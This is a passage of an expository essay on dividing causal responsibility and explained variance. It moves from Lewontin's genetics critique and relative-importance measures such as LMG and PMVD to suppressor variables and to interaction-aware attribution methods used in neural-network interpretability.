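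A third group points to data in which the measured interaction is small. Suppose A in the AND gate is on 99% of the time, while B is still on 50% of the time. The interaction then accounts for just 1% of the variance, and the best additive model accounts for the other 99%. Yet when A is off and B is on, the model predicts an output of 0.495, and the true output is 0. The model fails in exactly the cases that switching A off would produce, but those cases are so rare in the data that they barely affect the measured fit. The additive model is still a good one for someone who only wants to predict outputs in that population.

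### Can anyone apportion a single outcome?

Thirty years after Lewontin's paper appeared, Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, still thought that researchers under-appreciated several of its correct observations. Philosophers had meanwhile taken up its first premise, about bricks and mortar. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, Sober (2010) first asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question can be answered because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. A corn plant's height is different because neither genes nor an environment can produce any height without the other.

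Biologists can still ask which of the two accounts for more of the variation in a field of corn. Northcott (2006) reports in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that Sober concluded that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility and that different sciences understand the problem differently. This conclusion does not challenge Lewontin's first premise about the individual plant, and Lewontin's point about frequencies still applies to the population-level answer.

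Northcott wants one definition for physics and biology alike. The strength of a cause $C$ is

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W),$$

where $E$ is the level of the effect, $C_1$ the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ a chosen alternative and $W$ the background conditions. This has the same form as ablation, with $C_0$ as the reference value. A cause has as many strengths as there are alternatives and backgrounds to compare.

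He applies the definition to an imaginary field with three strains of corn and three fertilisers, all equally common. The best strain averages 10 cm more than the worst, the best fertiliser averages 60 cm more than the worst, and strain and fertiliser don't interact. Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance. The farmer can afford either to plant only the best strain or to extend the best fertiliser from a third of the plants to 40%. The strain would add 5 cm to the average height and the fertiliser only 3 cm, so she should buy seed. If she could afford to extend the fertiliser further, it could be the better purchase. The shares of variance therefore don't show which purchase is better, even though the effects are perfectly additive.

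In a second example, which has a weakness, a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain and can afford to replace only one of them. The yields are as follows.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

She should buy the new strain, which doubles her yield. But both strains average 5, so strain has no main effect, while the greenhouse has one. Northcott is wrong to conclude from this that ANOVA supports replacing the greenhouse, because the new greenhouse averages 4 and the old one 6. The interaction also accounts for 80% of the variance, which should discourage anyone from acting on main effects. The example does show that the better of two purchases can have a main effect of zero.

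Northcott also argues that one can apportion a single outcome even when its causes interact. For a corn plant that grew to 145 cm with the best seed and the best fertiliser, he calculates that the fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, and that the strain made a difference of 7.5 cm on the same basis. When the comparison is with no genes or no environment at all, genes and environment each have a strength of 145 cm.

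*Weighted Explanations in History* (Northcott, 2008) extends this to the battle of Waterloo. If neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone, taking away either army turns his defeat into no defeat. Each army therefore has a strength of 1, even if one had ten times as many soldiers as the other. The two strengths add up to twice the outcome, which Northcott accepts because he regards this as what non-additivity means.

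This answers Lewontin less directly than it seems to, because Lewontin denied that each interacting cause could have its own portion of the result, and Northcott's strengths are not portions. By Northcott's formula, the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks are each responsible for the whole wall. Northcott has shown that one can sensibly ask how much difference a cause made to a single event, provided one specifies the alternative and the background.

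The strength assigned to a cause can depend entirely on the background, as in an example that Northcott takes from Sober. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands by, ready to fire if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 when compared with a case in which neither man fires, and 0 when compared with one in which Watson fires instead.

### Heritability as local causation

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability against Lewontin since the 1990s. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, sets out his case in four claims: a local analysis can still be causal; its results carry over to similar environments even without additivity; additivity is fairly common in nature; and heritability estimates are useful in research, for instance on cancer.

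Oftedal accepts the first claim. To show that genes cause differences in a trait, it is enough to show that a difference in genes makes a difference to the trait in some particular setting. She compares this to pressing a key to move a cursor. The key press triggers the movement, and the wiring and software are the background that makes it possible. Sesardic holds the background fixed and asks about the trigger, as scientists often do, while Lewontin worries about what happens when the background changes.

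The gates support this, but only in one direction. With A on 90% of the time, B's 64% share under XOR reflects causal influence, because changing B changes the output. Changing A also changes the output, but A's share is zero. So when the causes vary independently, a positive share is evidence of causation in that population, but a share of zero is not evidence against it.

A true local claim may also have little practical use. Lewontin imagines a society in which genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers incomes. An analysis of variance would show that economic success is heritable. Genes do make a difference to income there, in the sense Sesardic accepts, but anyone who wants to change those incomes should address the employers' discrimination.

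The second claim holds for the AND gate. If the frequency of A falls from 90% to 88%, B's share falls from 82% to 79%. We can calculate this because A is the only other variable and we know its frequency. Oftedal objects that nobody knows which features of a home or a school matter for something like IQ, so nobody can tell whether two environments are close. She finds that Sesardic cites no good evidence for the third claim and mostly leaves his opponents to prove that interactions exist. Experiments on simpler traits in plants and animals have often found interactions. She agrees with him that heritability can help cancer researchers choose which factors to study, and concludes that Lewontin went too far in calling the method useless.

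### Variation that a cause explains

Even a local share has to separate causes from mere associations. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, define a "causal $R^2$" for this purpose. They take the average causal effect of $X$ from an experiment and build a model whose predictions differ by exactly that effect. They then shift the model so that its average prediction matches the average outcome, and measure how well it fits the ordinary population:

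$$\text{CR}^2 = 1 - \frac{E\big[(Y - M(X))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M$ is the shifted model. In data from Tennessee schools, class size predicted about 8% of the variance in reading scores but causally explained only about 3%. Most of its predictive power came from other differences between pupils in large and small classes.

The measure can be negative. If small classes help and schools put struggling pupils in them, class size evens out the scores, which would vary more without its effect.

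Stratton and Thor's causal $R^2$ accounts for confounding but still depends on the population. When the causes vary independently, it equals the ordinary share of explained variance, so in the AND gate B's share would still rise from 33% to 82% as A became more common. In XOR with equal frequencies, A has an average causal effect of zero and therefore a causal $R^2$ of zero. They describe the measure as the fall in variance after compensating every individual for the average effect of $X$, which differs from fixing $X$. Compensating for A in the equal-frequency AND gate lowers the variance from 3/16 to 1/8, whereas fixing A at on raises it to 1/4.

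In an estimate that combines an American trial of salt intake with a British survey of diet, sodium explains 6.8% of the variation in blood pressure among men and 0.8% among women. A given amount of sodium has, if anything, a slightly larger effect in women. Its share of the variation is smaller among women because their sodium intake varies less, their blood pressure varies more, and those who eat more salt tend to have lower blood pressure for other reasons. A doctor should therefore give both sexes similar advice about salt, but be slower to suspect salt as the reason for a particular woman's high blood pressure.

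### A small share and a large effect

The choice of outcome can shrink a share as easily as the choice of population. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in a single turn at bat in major-league baseball comes from differences in skill. The outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. A player's batting average is the proportion of turns that produce a hit, and Abelson took these averages to have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Skill then explains

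$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.270 \times 0.730} \approx 0.003,$$

or about a third of 1%. He put the question to staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, all of them familiar with explained variance, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

The arithmetic is right, but skill still matters. Over 1,000 turns, a batter with an average of 0.320 gets 320 hits and one with an average of 0.220 gets 220. The difference is hard to see in a single turn because most of the variance there comes from chance. In an unpublished reply, the biostatistician James Hanley worked out how skill's share of the variance grows when the outcome is a player's average over $m$ turns. Averaging divides the chance variance by $m$ and leaves the variance from skill unchanged. After 400 turns, skill explains a little over half of the variance, although no batter has improved.

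Abelson concluded that an influence with a tiny share of the variance can have a large effect if it acts repeatedly, as teaching and advertising do. He expected no such growth for influences that do not accumulate. Even without accumulation, a small share can mislead if the cause rarely varies. In the AND gate with A on 99% of the time, A's main effect accounts for 1% of the variance, but turning A off stops the output altogether.

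## Why correlated parts have no unique shares

Most of the examples so far assumed causes that vary independently, but words in a text and units in a network do not. When two variables are correlated, part of the output's variance exists only because they vary together, and that part can't be attributed to either one alone.

Let $F = x_1 + x_2$, where both variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance no longer vanishes, so

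$$\text{Var}(F) = 1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.6.$$

The covariance term of 1.6 is 44% of the total. It would be zero if either variable stopped varying, so assigning all of it to $x_1$ is as justified as assigning all of it to $x_2$.

Suppose an analyst asks first how much $x_1$ explains and then how much $x_2$ adds. Anyone who knows $x_1$ will guess $0.8x_1$ for $x_2$, and so $1.8x_1$ for the output. The variance of this guess is 3.24, or 90% of the total, and $x_2$ adds the other 10%. If the analyst starts with $x_2$ instead, $x_2$ explains 90% and $x_1$ adds 10%. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) shows that the first variable gets its own variance (1), the whole covariance term (1.6) and the part of the second variable's variance that it can predict (0.64), which add up to 3.24. With a correlation of −0.8, the first variable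 explains only 10% and the second adds 90%.

An analyst can avoid choosing an order by measuring each variable alone, but the shares here are then 90% and 90%, which add up to more than 100%. Measuring what each variable adds to the other gives 10% and 10%, which add up to less than 100%.

Functional ANOVA has the same problem. It gives main effects of $1.8x_1$ and $1.8x_2$, which leaves an "interaction" of $-0.8(x_1 + x_2)$ even though $F$ only adds its inputs. The three terms still sum to $F$, but they are no longer orthogonal, and their variances sum to 8.78, while the output's variance is 3.6. Correlation also changes what Sobol indices mean. When inputs are independent, the share of the output's variance that remains once all the other variables are known is the total index, which is never below the first-order index. Here that share is 0.1 and the first-order index is 0.9, so the difference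 between them no longer measures interaction.

### Averaging over the orders

In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed computing a variable's share in every possible order and taking the average. Statisticians call the method LMG after them. For $p$ variables, the share of variable $j$ is

$$\text{LMG}_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[R^2(S \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S)\right],$$

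where $S$ is a set of variables entered before $j$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those variables come first. In the example each variable gets the average of 90% and 10%, which is 50%.

Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, suggest that computation held the method back at first, since ten variables require 1,024 regressions. Researchers in several fields then reinvented it under other names. In 1992 Stufken pointed out that it is the Shapley value of $R^2$. The Shapley shares of variance described earlier come from the same calculation, but when variables are correlated, the calculation has to divide covariance as well as interactions.

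In 1960 Hoffman proposed a method that needs less computation, and Pratt later defended it. It multiplies each variable's coefficient by that variable's covariance with the output. The products add up to the explained variance, but they can be negative. For $2x_1 - x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, they give $x_1$ a share of 133% and $x_2$ a share of −33%. In her review *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping rejects the method because it can produce negative shares.

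LMG's main competitor is proportional marginal variance decomposition, or PMVD, which Feldman introduced in 2005. It also averages over orders but gives them unequal weights. With two variables, the weight of an order is inversely proportional to the variance still unexplained after the first variable. Feldman chose the weights so that a variable with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero, a requirement called exclusion.

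The two methods agree on $x_1 + x_2$ but not on $3x_1 + 4x_2$. At a correlation of 0.8, PMVD still gives shares of 36% and 64%, the same as for independent variables, while LMG gives 47% and 53%. As all the correlations approach 1, LMG's shares become equal, whatever the coefficients.

### Credit for a variable the function never uses

Now let $F = x_1$, with $x_2$ still correlated with $x_1$ at 0.8. If $x_1$ comes first, it explains all the variance. If $x_2$ comes first, it explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of it. LMG therefore gives 32% to a variable that does not appear in the function. PMVD gives $x_2$ nothing, because it puts all the weight on the order with $x_1$ first, which leaves no variance for $x_2$ to explain.

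Grömping defends shares of this kind when the causal order is unknown. Her three-variable argument also works with two. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, and $x_1$ causes the outcome, then changing $x_2$ changes the outcome, even though its coefficient is zero once $x_1$ is in the regression. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, changing $x_2$ does not change the outcome. The regression is the same in both cases, so she regards LMG's tendency to even out the shares as a precaution. This precaution is odd, though, because 32% is the average of 64% and 0% and is correct under neither causal order.

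For prediction, she recommends PMVD, because a variable with a coefficient of zero adds nothing if the others are available, which makes exclusion reasonable. For a causal interpretation with an unknown causal structure, she prefers LMG. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, makes the same distinction and labels LMG "explanation" and PMVD "prediction". The label "explanation" is too strong, since LMG suits causal questions only in that it does not assume a particular causal order.

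PMVD can also be unstable. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, the functions $F = x_1$ and $F = x_2$ have almost identical outputs, yet PMVD gives the entire share to whichever variable the function uses. LMG gives that variable about 51% and the other about 49%. An analyst estimating the coefficients from noisy data may not be able to tell which function is true. In Grömping's simulations of regressions with four variables, run 500 times for each setting, PMVD's shares varied distinctly more than LMG's when the correlations were positive, though less for variables whose true coefficient was zero.

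The choice of method matters on real data too. Grömping's review compares LMG and PMVD on fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, using five variables that include army draftees' education and their results in an army examination. Both methods rank education first, but PMVD gives it a much larger share than the examination, while LMG moves a good part of education's share to the examination. She concludes that no such measure has a convincing theoretical basis, but that they are useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. Anyone who can specify the causal structure should model it instead. She also warns that an intervention chosen using the shares may change the correlations themselves.

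### Suppressor variables

A variable can also be useful to a function while revealing nothing about the target by itself. Let $s$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ some independent noise, and suppose that the analyst can observe only

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) point out that the weights of 1 and −1 make the two variables look equally important, although $x_2$ contains only noise. A variable like $x_2$ is called a suppressor.

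The suppressor is informative only when combined with $x_1$. Among cases with the same $x_1$, a larger $d$ means a smaller $s$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore treats suppression as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become correlated when an analyst holds their common effect fixed.

The table compares the unused variable from $F = x_1$ with the suppressor, taking $s$ and $d$ to have equal variances.

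| Role of $x_2$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Explained by $x_2$ alone | Added after $x_1$ | LMG share | PMVD share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated but unused | 0 | 64% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Suppressor | −1 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

PMVD can still credit the suppressor, because exclusion only rules out a share for variables whose weight is zero. LMG credits one variable for carrying information that the function ignores, and gives the other a similar share because the calculation needs it, even though it carries no information.

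*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. In it, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker that indicates the disease differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

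One experiment tested how attribution methods treat suppressors, using 100 datasets of 1,000 small images at each of five signal strengths. An image's class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, and every pixel also carried correlated noise. Linear classifiers trained on these images became almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength. The experiment then measured how often each attribution method scored a class-related pixel above an unrelated one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

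LIME levelled off at around 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a pixel's values across images and record the loss of accuracy. SHAP did moderately well. The best methods, which came close to a perfect score, all used the covariance between pixels and the classifier's output. Both shuffling methods gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained signal without the distractor, than to the upper right corner, which contained the distractor without signal.

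Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores algebraically for a classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

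In one of their settings, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than the informative feature's. In other settings it is more than twice as large, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude the suppressor. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and shuffling all gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

The FIRM method gave the feature zero credit, because FIRM is the square root of the variance that a feature explains alone. Shapley shares of $R^2$ also gave it zero, but only when the same fitted model was used for every subset of features, which reduces the shares to Hoffman's products. If the model is retrained for each subset, as LMG requires, the feature gets nonzero credit.

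Whether a non-zero score is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls the methods that produce one "suppressor attributors", and *Feature salience* (2026) warns that they lead scientists to make false discoveries and people who want a better outcome to make changes that cannot help. But the score correctly describes the classifier, because overwriting $x_2$ changes the output. An engineer whose $x_2$ sensor has failed needs to know that. Wilming, Budding and colleagues recognise that importance can mean either an effect on the output or a statistical relationship with the target. They require the statistical relationship because they believe that people assume one when told a feature is important, but their experiment with synthetic images does not test that belief.

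The covariance scores have the opposite fault. If $F = x_1$ and the two variables have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ looks almost as important as $x_1$ even though the function ignores it. A rule that requires each feature to be related to the target by itself also fails for XOR, where neither feature is. *cc-Shapley* acknowledges that variables can jointly carry information that none of them carries alone.

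Gjølbye and colleagues tried to extend the covariance approach to non-linear models. Their test case has two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and three observed variables:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, a continuous version of XOR. LIME, KernelSHAP (a regression-based way of estimating SHAP scores) and gradients all gave the suppressor $x_3$ substantial importance. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, reduced the score of $x_3$ almost to zero. It fits a linear model around one input, then measures how each variable covaries with the linear model's output among nearby data.

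Their proof that the score should be exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method weights nearby points more heavily. With a bell-shaped weighting, the result holds only in the limit of a very wide neighbourhood, and the suppressor regains its score as the neighbourhood shrinks. The example is also awkward for the rule about single features. $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each unrelated to the label when taken alone, so the rule would reject all three variables.

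### Components that read the same stream

The components of a transformer are normally correlated. All the attention heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so variation in the stream can affect several heads at once, and later components also read what earlier ones wrote. These correlations would remain even if the input words were independent. Suppose two components respond to the stream $x$, which has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, through the weighted sums $u^\top x$ and $v^\top x$. The covariance of the two sums is $u^\top \Sigma v$, which is zero only for special pairs of weights.

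Suppose the stream carries a signal with variance 1 for how French a text looks. Two neurons in one layer both pass this signal on, and each adds an independent component with variance 1/4. Their correlation is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If both add their outputs to the same logit, the analyst again assigns 90% of the logit's variance to whichever neuron is counted first and 10% to the other. Nothing in the network sets this order either, because neurons in the same layer run in parallel. Suppressors are also possible, for example when one component writes a signal mixed with noise and a later one subtracts the noise.

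*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) addresses the related problem that networks often represent different input features in overlapping ways. The method passes each feature through the network alone to see what it can contribute. It then projects the network's predictions onto those contributions, in a direction that gives zero to anything the other features could have produced. On synthetic functions with known terms, the recovered terms scored 0.989 for agreement with the true ones, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP. For $F = x_1 + x_2$, this kind of projection returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves, which is the right way to divide the function. Dividing its variance is still a problem, because each term has a variance of 1 and the covariance term of 1.6 is left over.

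## Which premises of the statistical critique hold for neural networks

Two of Lewontin's premises, that causes interact and that their shares of variance change with the population, hold for networks as well as for people. His practical premise, that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, does not carry over to networks, because an analyst can rerun the same network with any input or activation changed.

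An analyst can therefore measure each entry in a network's norm of reaction with one run. Suppose two attention heads form an AND gate and the first is on for 99% of ordinary prompts. A geneticist in the same position would have to wait for the rare cases in which it is off, and could not be sure that those cases were otherwise like the rest. The analyst can switch the head off and keep the prompt fixed. If the network computes without randomness, one run is enough because the error term in Lewontin's equation contains only rounding error.

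The analyst can also break correlations. Two neurons that read the same stream vary together on natural prompts, but setting each by a separate coin toss makes them independent, and functional ANOVA then gives each an unambiguous share of the variance. Those shares apply to the coin-toss experiment, which includes states the network might never reach by itself. The variance on natural prompts remains just as hard to divide. Northcott's caution about norms of reaction also applies, since a table measured on one prompt may not hold for another.

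### The size of the table

GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. These 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and an analyst could test every pair on one prompt. But the heads have $2^{144}$ on/off combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, and testing them all at a billion runs a second would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. The results would still cover only one prompt, leave out the feed-forward blocks and treat each head as simply on or off.

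Lewontin's practical objection therefore still applies, but in a different form. Researchers can easily measure any single entry in the table, but there are too many to measure them all. They can either study few enough variables to fill in the whole table or make assumptions about the entries they don't measure.

### A complete table for three months

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose the smaller table. Their prompts describe an event that runs, for example, from January 13 to March 13, and state that the same amount of time passes between May 13 and a date that the model has to supply. The right continuation is "July". If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the numbers of the three months in the prompt, in order, the answer is month $C + (B - A)$, with January following December.

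The experiment used all $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations of three months, each with ten variants of the name, event and date. Every month appears equally often with every pair of values for the other two, so the three variables are exactly independent. In ordinary writing, by contrast, the two ends of a date range tend to be close together.

The puzzle resembles XOR with twelve values instead of two. Someone who knows only two of the months cannot narrow down the answer, because the third could make it any month. If a model's logits depended only on the right answer, all the variance in the logit of "July" would come from the three-way interaction, so no additive score for the separate months could explain any of it.

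The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Arora and colleagues applied functional ANOVA to the activation vector at the last token after each layer, not to the logits. Each term is therefore a vector, so they could subtract it from the activation, or keep only that term and the mean, and then run the remaining layers. They counted a trial as correct if the right month was among the model's top three choices. Without any intervention, the model was correct in 85.4% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

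The $AB$ interaction mattered most in layers 15 to 17. Removing it there sharply reduced accuracy, while keeping only this term and the mean preserved accuracy until about layer 17. From layer 18, the three-way term mattered most. Removing it there greatly reduced accuracy, while keeping only this term and the mean gave higher accuracy than leaving the model unmodified. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms may interfere with the computation in the last few layers. When they removed $AB$ at layer 15, the three-way term did not grow at layer 18 as it normally does, so the later term depends on the earlier one.

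In the middle layers, the gap between the two months concerned explained most of the variance within each of the other two pairwise terms, $BC$ and $CA$, just as it did for $AB$. But unlike removing $AB$, removing either of these terms had little effect on accuracy at any layer. When control prompts merely listed three months and the model had to repeat the second, all three pairwise terms were still strongly organised by the gaps, although they made up only a small part of the variation. This suggests that months appearing together produce this structure whether or not the task requires it.

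Removing a term shows that the model depends on something in it, but not that the model uses the gap between the months. To test whether it does, the researchers averaged the $AB$ vectors for each gap and swapped one average for another, for example replacing the two-month vector with the six-month vector. In the middle layers, this moved the answer four months later, as it should if the model uses the gap encoded in that term. Vectors from a version of the puzzle about hours of the day also worked in the months version. Six other models, from four families in all, showed the same order of events, though the change was more gradual in the two Gemma models.

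The interventions provide much more evidence than a list of shares, because they show that only some of the candidates from the decomposition matter. However, they change only the last token's activation, at one layer. Later layers can read the months again from earlier positions, so a term that looks unimportant at the last token could still matter elsewhere in the prompt.

The choice of distribution matters even in this balanced design. At layer 15 in one set of prompts, the $AB$ vectors had an average length of 7.4 when the two months were the same and 2.3 when they were seven months apart. Including repeated months made the terms look better organised, so the main results leave out the 408 combinations that contain one, although the researchers used all 1,728 to calculate the terms. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of months, and five months would need 248,832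 for each variant of the prompt.

### How well an additive formula predicts

With thousands of components, researchers have to make assumptions, and the simplest is that their effects are additive. COAR, Shah and colleagues' linear method, makes this assumption, so its accuracy indicates how well the assumption holds. The table shows the average correlation between COAR's predictions and the actual outputs for new random ablations.

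| Network and data | Components | Share ablated for fitting | Share ablated in test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 10% | 0.74 |
| | | | 15% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 1% | 0.89 |
| | | | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| | | | 5% | 0.83 |
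| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 1% | 0.66 |
| | | | 2.5% | 0.66 |
| | | | 5% | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.85 means that the predictions, after the best rescaling, account for 72% of the variance in the outputs. A correlation of 0.65 means they account for 42%. On ResNet-50, scores from ablating one filter at a time reached a correlation of only 0.34, so COAR is a large improvement, but it still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

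Some of this shortfall comes from estimating many scores from a limited number of ablations. This estimation error is probably a small part of the shortfall for ResNet-18, where Shah and colleagues used 50,000 ablations to fit 2,306 scores. Using a fifth as many ablations lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. Most of the remaining variance for ResNet-18 is presumably due to interactions.

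These tests also favour an additive formula, because they leave most of the network intact. Suppose a network's output is the sum of an AND gate with two heads and an OR gate with two others, and an analyst randomly ablates each head 5% of the time. The best linear formula then accounts for 95% of the variance, a correlation of 0.97. But either OR head can keep its gate on alone, and random ablation removes both in only one run in 400. In those runs, the formula predicts that the OR gate contributes 0.90 on average, when it actually contributes 0. This error matters to an analyst who wants to disable the OR gate, because that requires removing both heads.

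The scores also depend on how much of the network the analyst ablates. For the same two gates, each head's score would be as follows.

| Procedure | Head in the AND gate | Head in the OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Fit a linear formula, 5% ablated | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fit a linear formula, 10% ablated | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fit a linear formula, 50% ablated | 0.50 | 0.50 |
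| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All of these scores are correct for the same network with the same reference value. The procedures differ only in how often each combination of heads occurs, so the scores depend on the population, as Lewontin described. The analyst chooses these frequencies, whereas in nature they result from history. Shah and colleagues found the same dependence in ResNet-50. Scores fitted with 5% of the filters ablated made better predictions when the test ablated few filters, and scores fitted with 10% ablated did better when it ablated more.

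An additive formula can still be good enough for choosing which components to change. Shah and colleagues used COAR scores to pick eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on images in which a small blue square falsely indicated an aeroplane. Adding the square to test images reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 components raised accuracy on those images to 84% and lowered accuracy on images without the square by at most one percentage point.

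These sets were chosen deliberately, so they are stronger evidence for the scores than random ablations. But they test the ranking more than the predicted size of the effect, because the analyst can try different numbers of components and keep the number that works best. They also concern behaviours that a few ablations can change, and a behaviour with many backup components would be harder to find this way.

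### Searching for a few large interactions

SPEX, which found the four-word interaction in the trolley problem, makes the less drastic assumption that only a few interactions are large. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) also applied it to a film review containing the words "never fails to impress". Additive methods gave positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identified the double negative.

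SPEX masks each word or sentence half the time, independently of the others. Functional ANOVA then takes a particularly simple form, with one number $F(T)$ for each group of features $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

Here $S$ is the set of features left unmasked and $f(S)$ is the model's output. The sign depends on whether $S$ contains an odd or even number of the features in $T$. The variance due to each group is $F(T)^2$. For AND, the two main effects and the interaction each have a coefficient of size 1/4, so each has a variance of 1/16, as calculated earlier.

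A prompt with 100 features has about 79 million groups of one to five features, too many to test one by one. SPEX instead uses masks that combine many coefficients into a smaller number of totals. If only a few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the runs with certain features switched between masked and unmasked. A large coefficient changes sign whenever an odd number of its features have switched, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. An error-correcting code from telecommunications makes it possible to read this pattern despite noise from the small coefficients. For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs.

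Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They report that on long inputs it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than additive scores did, measured by $R^2$ on new random masks. They also warn that the method can fail if many interactions are large.

Its successor, *ProxySPEX*, uses about a tenth as many runs by assuming that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. If "never", "fails" and "impress" have an important joint effect, for example, pairs of these words probably have one too. In samples from two tasks, dropping one feature from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees to the masked outputs, because trees build up combinations one feature at a time, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy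 of the full set of trees.

The strongest evidence against simple additivity is that LASSO, an additive regression model, stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. A lack of data cannot explain the plateau. With few masks, though, an additive model can be the better choice. At the largest number of masks in this comparison, the original SPEX beat LASSO at finding influential features on only one of four datasets.

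The assumption behind ProxySPEX also fails for XOR, where two features have a large joint effect but neither has an effect on its own. A tree that chooses one feature at a time therefore gains nothing by splitting on either one first. The months puzzle has the same structure when the months vary, so a search that works well on film reviews could miss an important interaction.

Human judgements give some support to the interactions that SPEX finds. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations form a flat set, whereas SPEX produces logical combinations. Agreement therefore confirms which sentences matter but not how the model combines them. The paper also notes that SPEX has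 been tested on only a handful of datasets.

For internal components, the case for interactions is more practical. Researchers could remove more attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they chose the heads with ProxySPEX than when they used LASSO.

### Shapley values for neurons and experts

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) disable combinations of units to estimate each unit's Shapley value. This value takes interactions between units into account but does not list them. As with the logic gates, the score does not show whether a unit works alone, works only with another unit, or can be replaced by another unit.

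Their removal tests recover some of that information. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, all with more than 90% accuracy. In a network trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons lowered accuracy to 50%, while removing the other 160 lowered it only slightly. Removing all 200 would leave accuracy no better than chance (about 10%), a loss of at least 80 percentage points. The first two losses add up to much less than this, so each group must be able to partly compensate for the loss of the other.

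With regularisation, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance and removing the other 160 had no effect, so the two losses add up almost exactly to the loss from removing both groups. Whether a network is "additive enough" can therefore depend on how it was trained and how its parts are grouped. It also depends on which output is measured. Accuracy counts a digit as correctly recognised until a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, so small losses in the right answer's margin can add up smoothly without changing accuracy until then.

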